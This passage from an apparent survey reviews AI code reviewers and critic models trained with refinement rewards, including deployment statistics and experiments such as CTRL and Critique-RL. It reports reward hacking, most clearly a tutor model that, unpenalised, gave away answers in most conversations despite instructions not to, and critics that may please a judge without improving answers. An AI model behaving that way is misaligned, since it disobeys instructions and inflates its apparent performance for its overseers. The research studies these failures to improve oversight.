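Software companies now use critics on real code, usually when a programmer or coding agent submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding system. They write that CriticGPT influenced the design but was made for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw a short piece of code on its own, whereas the Codex reviewer can search the whole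 codebase and run programs. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped a model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further.

OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, Trębacz and colleagues want comments for which

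p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

is as large as possible. Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. The value is then 80p − 30 minutes, so the comment is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. A correct remark about style that saves only five minutes isn't worth making at any probability, since it takes longer than that to check.

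The best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms is different when a critic provides rewards during training. The critic can be oversensitive there because no programmer has to read its false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training check and the deployed reviewer as separate tasks.

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Comments on human-written pull requests led to a change 53% of the time, compared with 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex.

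The gap between human and Codex code is small and may only reflect different kinds of work. It still deserves attention because the reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so the reviewer could miss the kinds of mistakes the generator makes. When OpenAI tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed and gradually reduced its computation, the share it caught fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code.

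Anthropic published figures for its own code reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings and rank them by severity. After the company introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

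Two independent studies of open-source projects found less favourable results. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. They counted a change only if it addressed the comment and remained when the project accepted the pull request. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and counted how often a person marked the discussion as resolved.

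| Source | What counts as acceptance | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | engineers did not mark the finding incorrect | over 99% | not reported |
| Cynthia and colleagues | someone marked the discussion resolved | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (GitHub Copilot) | not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | the author changed the code | 52.7% | not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | a related change survived in the accepted code | 24.5% | 47.6% |
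| Zhong and colleagues | the project adopted the reviewer's suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The rates come from different tools and projects, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers, but they show how much the definition of acceptance can matter. Only the fourth row, which covers reviews of human-written code, and the fifth compare AI with people. In both, the AI reviewers' rate was much lower. However, the AI reviewers made more than three times as many code suggestions. Multiplying the totals by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people, so programmers got about as many usable suggestions from AI but had many more unused ones to deal with. Zhong and colleagues also found that the adopted AI suggestions added more to the size and complexity of the code.

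### Why acceptance is weaker evidence than planted flaws

When researchers plant a flaw, they know what the critic should find and can count what it misses. Acceptance rates cover only the comments the critic made, so a critic that makes one obvious comment and overlooks five serious bugs could have a perfect acceptance rate. OpenAI's test on confirmed issues measures misses, but only for bugs somebody had already found. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix, which is closer to what matters, but they give no figures.

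Acceptance is also an unreliable sign that a comment was right. Programmers may change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer, close a discussion without fixing anything, or act on a comment but leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which people had replied to the AI reviewer. In 114 of them, the programmer had accepted the comment. In another 112, the programmer defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

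Programmers can misjudge comments even on their own code. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says she several times thought a Codex comment was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also struggled to judge comments on code they hadn't written. A busy author may reject a correct comment if confirming it would take an hour.

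Planted flaws may not resemble the errors a generator really makes, and CriticGPT's narrower lead on ChatGPT's own bugs suggests that the difference can be large. A planted-flaw test can therefore overestimate how well a critic will do in practice, but it does measure what the critic misses.

Deployment also changes the human reviewer's role. In the OpenAI experiments, a person always read the critique and made the final judgement. Trębacz reports that some programmers have begun to treat the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, although people may have looked at some of them without commenting. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other agents.

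## Training experiments that reward a critique when the fix works

Collecting human judgements of critiques is slow, and even experienced programmers misjudge some. On tasks with an answer key, researchers can avoid relying on these judgements by using a refinement reward, which scores the revised answer instead of the critique.

Suppose a program crashes when its input is an empty list. The critic gets a reward for pointing this out if the revised program passes its tests. It gets nothing for a fluent complaint about variable names, because the program still crashes. The critic also loses the reward if a false criticism leads the generator to break a program that was already correct.

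### An early version with GPT-3

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The paper treated GPT-3 as a model that could be prompted but not retrained. The critic was first fine-tuned on example critiques and then trained with PPO. It read a task and GPT-3's answer and wrote a critique, which GPT-3 used to revise the answer. The critic's reward depended on how closely the revision matched a reference answer.

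They trained a separate critic for each of three tasks. The first was topic-based summarisation, with the task and human critiques taken from Saunders and colleagues' project. The second was planning everyday activities such as riding a bus, with only 253 training examples. The third was sorting lists of 3 to 12 words alphabetically, for which a program made the errors and wrote the matching critiques.

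For summaries and plans, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word sequences a text shares with a reference. For sorted lists, it was

1 − (word edits needed to correct the list) ÷ (length of the longer list)

If the right order is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision leaves out "mug", the revision is one edit away from the correct four-word list, so the reward is 0.75.

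| Source of the critique | Plans (ROUGE-1) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Lists sorted perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | not reported | not reported | 63.7% |
| A fixed instruction, "Improve the answer." | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9% |
| Critic after supervised training only | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9% |

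Reinforcement learning improved the critic on all three tasks, most of all on sorting. The supervised critic had learned from artificial errors that didn't match GPT-3's real ones, and its advice made many correct lists wrong. Reinforcement learning fixed this, but the final critic beat the fixed instruction by only 0.2 percentage points, or about two lists in the 1,000-list test set. On plans, it closed about an eighth of the gap between the supervised critic and the reference critiques. Akyürek and colleagues also tried smaller critics on the planning task and found that larger ones gained more from reinforcement learning.

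Some of their examples show how the reward can fail to reflect a critique's quality. For a plan to ride the bus, the critic correctly pointed out that the person has to be at the bus stop first. GPT-3 then inserted "walk to the bus stop" after "ride the bus", and the critic's reward depended on that misplaced edit. In another case, a vague remark that a summary had left out a character's anger led GPT-3 to add a useful detail.

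### Training a critic with unit tests

Xie and colleagues used a stricter reward in CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), which trains a critic on programming problems that come with unit tests. These tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The critic and generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic changed during training.

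The researchers began with 18,820 competitive programming problems. They had the model write a solution to each, ran the tests and turned the result into a hint. If the solution passed every test, the hint was to give brief positive feedback. If it failed every test, the hint was to tell the generator to start again. Otherwise, the hint contained a failed test's input, expected output and actual output, or the code that had crashed and the error message.

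The model then wrote a critique using the hint, which it was told not to mention. The researchers discarded critiques that mentioned the hint anyway. They then removed the hints from the remaining examples and fine-tuned the critic on them, so that it would learn to write similar critiques from the problem and solution alone.

After this supervised stage, they trained the critic with the refinement reward. The objective was

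J(θ) = average of R(y), where c comes from Q_θ(c | x, y₀) and y comes from π(y | x, y₀, c)

Here x is the problem, y₀ is the first solution, c is the critique and y is the revision. Q_θ is the critic, with trained parameters θ, and π is the fixed generator. R(y) is the reward, either 1 or 0. Because training uses only the generator's outputs, the method also works with a generator whose parameters are secret.

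### Why the reward is noisy

To improve J, the researchers need its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the critic's parameters. They have to estimate it from samples, and each sample depends on two random draws, the critic's critique and the generator's revision. Suppose one critique leads to a fix 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the generator makes one revision after each, then 36% of the time only the better critique leads to a fix, 16% of the time only the worse one does, and 48% of the time both revisions succeed or both fail.

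Xie and colleagues say the gradient's variance is proportional to the number of possible critiques times the number of possible revisions. This can only be a rule of thumb, since almost all of those critiques and revisions have a negligible chance of being generated.

They first tried PPO, but its value network gave unstable predictions. They think this happened because a critique's quality depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to attribute the reward to particular parts. Akyürek and colleagues had found that PPO worked best in their early experiments, but their critics wrote at most 150 tokens and received graded rewards, while the code critic could write up to 768 tokens and received only a 1 or a 0.

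Xie and colleagues therefore switched to GRPO. For each solution, the critic wrote a group of eight critiques, and the generator made one revision after each. The credit, or advantage, of critique i was

A_i = (R(y_i) − μ) ÷ σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share p of the critiques succeeds, each successful critique gets √((1 − p) ÷ p) and each unsuccessful one gets −√(p ÷ (1 − p)). A lone success among the eight gets +2.65, and a lone failure gets −2.65.

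The critic learns nothing when all eight critiques in a group succeed or all eight fail, so much of the effort on hard problems is wasted. If each critique has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight contains both successes and failures only about 34% of the time. At a 1% chance, that falls to about 8%. A critic that starts with some skill will produce mixed groups more often, which helps explain why both projects began with supervised training.

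The method also needs a lot of computation, because every critique requires a revision and a run of the tests. With four first solutions per problem, eight critiques per solution and two passes through the data, the full set of problems would need about 1.2 million revisions.

### Results on CodeContests

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests with the same generator used in its training. The table gives corrected and spoiled solutions as percentages of all problems. The critics had no access to the tests except where noted.

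| Feedback given to the generator | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Self-critique with access to test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Self-critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critique from GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Supervised critic | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL critic, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
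| CTRL critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |
| CTRL critic, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The supervised critic's feedback fixed more wrong solutions than the untrained model's, but it also broke more correct ones, so accuracy was the same. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by 3.4 points, about 1.2 from fixing more wrong solutions and about 2.2 from breaking fewer correct ones. GPT-4o's feedback fixed slightly more solutions than the CTRL critic's but broke more than twice as many.

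The untrained model's critiques also raised accuracy to 11.76% when it could see the test results. After reinforcement learning, the critic raised accuracy as much without seeing the results. Giving the generator only the raw test results helped much less, which suggests that it benefited from having the failure explained.

The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of 106.1%, from five rounds of critique and revision with the trained critic. Accuracy rose from 7.88% to 16.24%, a gain of 8.36 percentage points, so the generator still failed more than four problems in five. Some of the gain could have come from having more attempts, since five rounds with the untrained critic raised accuracy to 9.21%, about 7 points less than with the trained one.

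Reinforcement learning improved the critic's verdicts much less. The average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during supervised training, then only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues likewise found that the refinement reward was not enough by itself, and *RefCritic* (2025) adds a reward for correct verdicts.

### Other tests and a stronger generator

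Xie and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and MBPP+, a set of basic ones. They then replaced the generator with GPT-4o, without retraining the critic. The table shows accuracy after one round of critique, except where five rounds are marked.

| Generator and test | No critique | Untrained Qwen critic | GPT-4o critic | CTRL critic | CTRL critic, five rounds |
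|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CodeContests | 7.88% | 8.36% | 10.67% | 11.76% | 16.24% |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.54% | 32.14% | 32.32% | 33.21% | 33.39% |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.83% | 77.83% | 77.46% | 78.84% | 78.68% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61% | 20.24% | 20.97% | 23.03% | 25.45% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32% | 35.36% | 34.82% | 33.39% | 34.11% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67% | 76.67% | 77.41% | 77.83% | 77.94% |

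With the Qwen generator, the CTRL critic did best on all three tests, but its lead was much smaller on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+ than on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, extra rounds added almost nothing. Each result is an average of five runs, but the table has no margins of error, so the one-point gain on MBPP+ may be due to chance.

The GPT-4o results matter more for oversight because they show how much a critic can help a generator that it didn't train with and that may be more capable. Xie and colleagues present them as evidence that a weaker critic can guide a stronger model. But the two generators were almost equally accurate on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, so only CodeContests tests the claim properly. The trained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests by 2.4 points in one round and 4.8 in five, while GPT-4o's critiques of its own solutions barely helped. On LiveCodeBench, both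 untrained critics helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

The critic improved results on CodeContests less with GPT-4o than with Qwen, although it corrected a slightly larger share of GPT-4o's wrong solutions (6.3% compared with 5.1%). The main reason is that GPT-4o had more correct solutions to begin with. The critic turned a similar share of correct solutions into wrong ones for both models (about 12% for GPT-4o and 11% for Qwen), but this lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.55 points, compared with 0.85 for Qwen.

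This is encouraging evidence for weaker critics, but it comes from a task where tests could show whether the critic's advice worked, and the critic had practised on thousands of such problems. That training signal isn't available when a supervisor needs help because nobody can check the answers, so the critic would have to rely on skill learned from checkable problems carrying over.

Before training, the researchers also ran a small experiment with Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters as critics and generators. They gave the critics test results and concluded that critics weaker than their generators typically make the answers worse, but their figures don't clearly support this. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one lowered accuracy by 9% in relative terms, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 30%.

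Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, studied newer open models on a larger scale. They paired 13 models, without any special training, as "students", which answered questions, and "teachers", which criticised wrong answers. Of two teachers with the same student, the one that solved fewer problems on its own first attempts was the better teacher in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the task. Skill at solving problems therefore helps predict which models will give good feedback, but there are many exceptions.

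### Whether the critic hands over the solution

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warned that a critic can learn to write out the solution for the generator to copy, and this could happen in competitive programming. The critique might then leave out what was wrong with the original attempt, which a human reviewer needs to know. Such a critic would also be limited to problems it could solve itself, so it would be least useful when the generator is much more capable than it is.

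Xie and colleagues told their critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward didn't depend on whether it complied, and they don't report checking. One of their sample critiques shows how hard it can be to separate criticism from a solution. The programming problem is to decide whether numbers can be placed in a circle, given which neighbours must be equal and which must differ. The critic writes that the program mishandles the point where the circle closes. It then suggests grouping the positions that must be equal, checking that unequal neighbours fall into different groups, and answering "yes" if there is no conflict. This is a complete method, so the generator only has to write the code.

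Other measurements fit both explanations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, revised programs scored 0.313 against the originals with the CTRL critic and 0.482 with self-critique. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the critic recommends larger changes when necessary, but a critic that often supplied a new solution would also lower the similarity. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals. In one sample, the critic recommended checking every possible substring with nested loops, a simple but slow method.

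A tutoring experiment provides the clearest measurement of the problem. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor through conversations with a simulated student about mathematics problems. The tutor's reward was the share of the student's final answers that were correct, minus a penalty λ if judge models found that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly. A different judge model checked for leaked solutions on 500 new problems.

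| Tutor | Gain in the student's accuracy | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, training made the tutor look far more effective, but the tutor also gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. It sometimes did this indirectly by asking questions such as "2+3=?", even when its instructions told it not to reveal answers. An instruction like the one in the CTRL prompt is therefore weak protection when the reward favours disobeying it.

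With the largest penalty in the table, the tutor still helped the student almost twice as much as it had before training. Training added about 25 points without the penalty and 10 with it, so a large part of the apparent improvement seems to have come from the tutor giving away solutions. The penalty may also have discouraged some legitimate help. These proportions may not apply to code critics, since revealing a program takes much more text than revealing a number.

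*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), another study of tutoring, gives a reward only if the conversation passes a check that the tutor never provided the solution, either word for word or by leaving only trivial work. The study requires this because a leaked answer turns the student's task into copying.

Researchers can also test how much the criticism itself contributes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares feedback with the reference answer removed, the reference answer without a critique, and a generic message that the solution contains errors. Its critic also drops any comment that reveals the reference answer, unless the student's solution already contains it. The study uses critiques to train the model that answers, but researchers could run the same comparison on a trained critic. If removing the answer from its feedback eliminated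 most of the benefit, the critic would mainly be helping by solving the problem.

A critic can be useful without giving away answers. Cupiał and colleagues used a judge model to check their untrained teachers' feedback on two tasks and found that no more than 5% of it leaked the answer, yet the best teachers still helped considerably. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, students' average accuracy after up to ten attempts was 43.9% without feedback, 48.6% with their own feedback and 60.5% with the best teacher for each student. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each teacher after seeing the results.

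In the same experiment, ten attempts without feedback raised accuracy on Omni-MATH by about 21 points, although part of that gain came from using the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. The gain from retrying largely cancels out during GRPO training, because every critique in a group gives the generator one more attempt and the advantage depends only on differences within the group. A comparison of revised answers with first answers still includes this gain, unless researchers add a control such as Saunders and colleagues' direct refinements.

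### Later experiments with newer models

Later projects have changed the task as well as the models, so they aren't strict replications of CTRL. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) removes the need for an answer key. The generator makes several revisions after each critique, and the reward depends on whether a judge prefers them to the original answer. Using several revisions should make the reward less noisy. But the critic may learn to prompt revisions that appeal to the judge without being more correct.

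*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) used GRPO to train small open models to advise commercial ones. In a test on United States tax rules, the advisor read the generator's first attempt and gave advice, and the generator then revised its answer. With GPT-4.1 mini as the generator, accuracy was 64.8% without advice, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained advisor also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, which was not used in its training, from 67.2% to 85.6%.

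This agrees with the CodeContests result that a small critic can help a stronger generator, and the gain is larger. But the test had only 25 problems, so 18.4 points is between four and five problems. The training problems also came from the same set of tax cases, so the advisor may have learned rules or common mistakes specific to that set. Asawa and colleagues trained with the cheaper model because they estimated that 32,000 calls to a frontier model would cost thousands of dollars.

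*AdviSD* (2026) deals with advice that sounds plausible but doesn't change what the generator does. It uses the advisor to calculate the probability of the generator's recorded response with and without the advice, then uses the size of the difference to choose which examples to learn from. With 8-billion-parameter advisors for Gemini and Claude models, this method scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher than GRPO alone on a test of tool use.

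Asawa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter advisor for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and found no significant improvement. They suggest that the generator already had whatever knowledge the advisor could have learned. The reasoning tasks where training an advisor did help involved specialised knowledge that they expected to be rare in the generators' training data, so the advisor may have helped more by supplying that knowledge than by finding errors in the reasoning.

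## Training experiments that combine rewards for judging and advising

The refinement reward made Xie and colleagues' code critic more useful to the generator but barely improved its verdicts. Xi and colleagues found the same weakness in critics for mathematics and traced it to the reward. Their method, Critique-RL, adds a discrimination reward and trains the critic in two stages, first for verdicts alone and then for both verdicts and revisions.

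### Three rewards based on the revised answer

Xi and colleagues first ran a small experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned one copy as a generator, to solve problems and revise its answers after a critique, and another as a critic. They kept the generator fixed and trained the critic by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards.

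Let R(y) be 1 if the first answer y matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and let y′ be the revised answer. The rewards were

- refinement reward: R(y′)
- change reward: R(y′) − R(y)
- correction reward: 1 if y is wrong and y′ is right, 0.2 if both are right, and 0 if y′ is wrong

| First answer, then revision | Refinement reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
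| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The refinement and change rewards made the critic too cautious. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't correct many more wrong answers, because the critic tended to encourage it to leave answers alone. The correction reward made the critic ask for changes too readily. The generator corrected more wrong answers, but the critic's feedback still risked making right answers wrong.

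The refinement and change rewards could be expected to behave alike, because for any given first answer they differ only by R(y), which the critique can't affect. On average, they therefore push training in the same direction. Under the correction reward, correcting a wrong answer earns 1, while spoiling a right one forfeits only 0.2. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore gain by asking for changes to every answer, as long as this corrected more than one answer for every five it spoiled. Under the refinement reward, it would gain only if it corrected more answers than it spoiled.

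Xi and colleagues measured the critic's verdict accuracy separately on right and wrong answers and found that each of the three rewards improved one and worsened the other. They suggest this happened because all three rewards depend on the generator's answers and not on the critic's verdict.

If the critic rejects a wrong answer but the generator can't fix it, the critic gets the same reward as if it had approved the answer. The critic also loses nothing when it rejects a right answer and the generator keeps that answer. It may therefore be easier for the critic to raise its reward by generally favoring approval or rejection than by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

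### Rewarding verdicts first

The first stage of Critique-RL uses only a discrimination reward D, which is 1 if the critic's final verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of

D − β × KL(supervised critic, current critic)

where the KL term penalises drift from the critic that came out of fine-tuning. The critic also judges each step of the solution, but the reward depends only on the final verdict. This stage doesn't need the generator to revise anything, which saves computation.

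The second stage starts from the resulting critic and maximises the average of

R(y′) + β₁D − β₂ × KL(stage-one critic, current critic)

The term β₁D still rewards a correct verdict when the revision fails, and the KL penalty keeps the critic close to a version that already judges well. The paper's main text gives β₁ as 0.2, but its appendix gives 0.9, which would make a correct verdict worth almost as much as a correct revision. The appendix tests only values from 0.88 to 0.92, so the experiments don't show how much the choice between 0.2 and 0.9 matters.

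On MATH, a set of competition problems, the first stage raised the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the generator's accuracy after revision rose much less, from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage raised verdict accuracy to 82.8% and accuracy after revision to 48.6%. In one of the paper's examples, the critics from both stages find the same error, but only the stage-two critic's advice leads the generator to the right answer.

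### Results on mathematics

Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with a supervised critic and with two methods whose rewards depend only on the generator's results, not on the critic's verdict. These were CTRL (Xie and colleagues' method) and Retroformer (an earlier method that uses PPO). The table gives results when Qwen2.5-7B is both generator and critic, with verdict accuracy in brackets. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

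| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% |
| Supervised | 51.84% (67.59%) | 78.77% (79.42%) | 59.45% (68.67%) |
| Retroformer | 52.34% (68.03%) | 80.82% (77.05%) | 63.39% (70.56%) |
| CTRL | 53.86% (71.42%) | 81.35% (83.44%) | 64.96% (71.66%) |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% (85.20%) | 87.72% (90.43%) | 65.75% (78.09%) |

Some of the 12.7-point gain on MATH may come from the generator having a second try. But every critic in the table gave it one, and Critique-RL still beat the supervised critic by 6.6 points and CTRL by 4.5 on MATH.

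The gain on AQuA is very small. The percentages match a test of 254 questions, on which the generator got 161 right without a critic, 165 with CTRL and 167 with Critique-RL. Poor verdicts seem to be a large part of the reason. When an answer key decided which answers needed revision, accuracy with the Critique-RL critic rose to 78.3%. However, a generator told that its multiple-choice answer is wrong can rule out that option, so it might improve even with useless advice.

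The same test on MATH gives better evidence that the advice improved too. When the answer key was used to judge the answers, accuracy was 63.1% with the Critique-RL critic and 57.6% with the CTRL critic. Neither critic had to judge the answers, so the 5.5-point difference must come from the rest of the critiques' content. Xi and colleagues conclude that training a critic to judge also helps it advise, but they don't measure how often the critic supplies the solution, which could also produce this difference.

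GPT-4o rated 93.3% of 600 critiques that had led to successful corrections as high quality. That sample excludes every critique that failed or made a correct answer wrong, so it can't show how reliable the critic is overall.

The critics also improved accuracy on two sets of problems absent from their training. On SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic word problems, the 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy was 80.3% alone, 85.1% with CTRL and 89.7% with Critique-RL. On TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, science and finance, the figures were 19.4%, 21.1% and 21.4%. The improvement was larger on SVAMP, whose problems more closely resemble the training data.

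### How much better verdicts helped

Critique-RL's lead over CTRL was usually larger in verdict accuracy than in accuracy after revision. The table shows both leads in percentage points, including tests in which Xi and colleagues changed the generator. The two DeepSeek rows use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, and the 72B rows use a generator about ten times the size of the critic. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH.

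| Generator and test | Lead in verdict accuracy | Lead in accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 13.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AQuA | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B, GSM8K | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B, TheoremQA | 29.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TheoremQA | 25.5 | 2.0 |

A correct verdict does little to improve the final answer if the generator can't fix the error or would have ignored a wrong verdict anyway. The clearest example is AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition problems that the generator answered correctly about 12% of the time. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy from the supervised critic's 22.7% to 53.4%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 12.3% to 13.8%.

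The large improvements in verdict accuracy on hard problems should also be compared with the accuracy of a critic that always gives the same verdict. With the DeepSeek generator on TheoremQA, the comparison critics approved nearly every answer, and Critique-RL reduced that bias enough to reach a verdict accuracy of 51%. But the generator was wrong 78% of the time, so a critic that always output "incorrect" would have scored 78%.

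Accuracy on that test rose from 21.6% to 29.8% with the supervised critic, although the critic rejected very few answers. The second try probably accounts for most of this gain. Critique-RL raised accuracy only 0.6 points further, to 30.4%.

The results with the 72-billion-parameter generator matter most for supervising stronger models, because they are some evidence that a critic can help a much larger generator. The smaller critic raised the generator's accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.1 on TheoremQA, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for CTRL. The TheoremQA gain was about the same as with Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, but the MATH-500 gain was far smaller than the 12.7 points Qwen2.5-7B gained on MATH.

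Xi and colleagues also tried the method on news summaries, which have no answer key. A reward model scored the first and revised summaries, and the critic's reward for judging was higher the closer its score was to the reward model's. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries scored higher. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the critic may have learned what that model scores highly without making the summaries better for readers.

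### Which parts of the method matter

In experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model, Xi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to find out what each contributed. Verdict accuracy is again in brackets.

| Version | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% (82.8%) | 56.7% (69.9%) |
| No stage one | 47.6% (79.7%) | 53.9% (66.5%) |
| No stage two | 45.9% (78.7%) | 54.7% (68.2%) |
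| Stage two without the discrimination reward or KL penalty | 47.3% (77.7%) | 53.5% (61.6%) |
| Stage two with the change reward | 48.2% (82.6%) | 53.9% (68.4%) |
| Stage two with the correction reward | 47.7% (82.0%) | 54.7% (68.4%) |

Removing the first stage lowered the MATH score by only one point. The combined reward in the second stage produced most of the improvement by itself, so it seems to matter more than the order of training. The version without the first stage may also have had less training in total, in which case the first stage itself contributed even less.

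The change reward should give the critic the same incentives as the refinement reward, so the difference between their results gives a rough idea of the noise. The two versions differ by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. Removing stage one also lowered the AQuA score by 2.8 points, or seven questions. Without repeated training runs, differences of this size are weak evidence that any particular part of the method helps.

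The best support for the diagnosis is that verdicts became less accurate when the second stage used only the refinement reward. On AQuA, verdict accuracy fell from 68.2% after stage one to 61.6%. On MATH, it fell by one point instead of rising by four.

When Xi and colleagues repeated both training stages on MATH, accuracy after revision rose from 48.6% to 51.0%, and verdict accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.5%.

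### Whether a critic is worth the computation

One round with a critic takes three generations: the first answer, the critique and the revision. The same computation could produce three independent answers, and a majority vote would pick the most common one. Xi and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches on MATH with 7-billion-parameter models. They took the vote over answers from a generator they had improved with reinforcement learning, but paired the critic with the original generator. When they ran several rounds with the critic, they also took a majority vote over the revised answers.

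| Generations per question | Majority vote without a critic | With Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.39% | 58.40% |
| 6 | 55.04% | 59.10% |
| 12 | 56.75% | 65.91% |

One round with the critic beat a vote over 12 answers, which used four times as many generations. This is a stronger comparison than the usual one between a first answer and its revision, because both approaches get extra attempts. But the number of generations is only a rough measure of the compute and memory used, because the critic has to read the first answer, the generator has to read both the answer and the critique, and the system has to store two models.

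SCoRe, which trains a generator to correct its own answers, reached 56.5% on MATH with only two generations and one model, 1.9 points below the result with the critic. Xi and colleagues point out that a separate critic can also be used with other generators, although this is less useful given the small gains for the 72-billion-parameter model.

### A different reward for each change in the answer

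The changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right also matter when training the generator. *ReCrit* trains a generator to respond to feedback on its answers to science questions, without a separate critic model. The feedback comes from fixed templates that challenge the first answer, ask the model to check it or express support. None identifies an error, and the researchers choose among them at random so that the model can't use the tone of the feedback to decide whether to change its answer.

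The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong and −1 for abandoning a right one. The penalty for staying wrong is small because the question may be too hard. The model corrected fewer answers with no such penalty than with a penalty of 0.1. Raising the penalty to 0.4 also reduced corrections, and it led the model to abandon more right answers.

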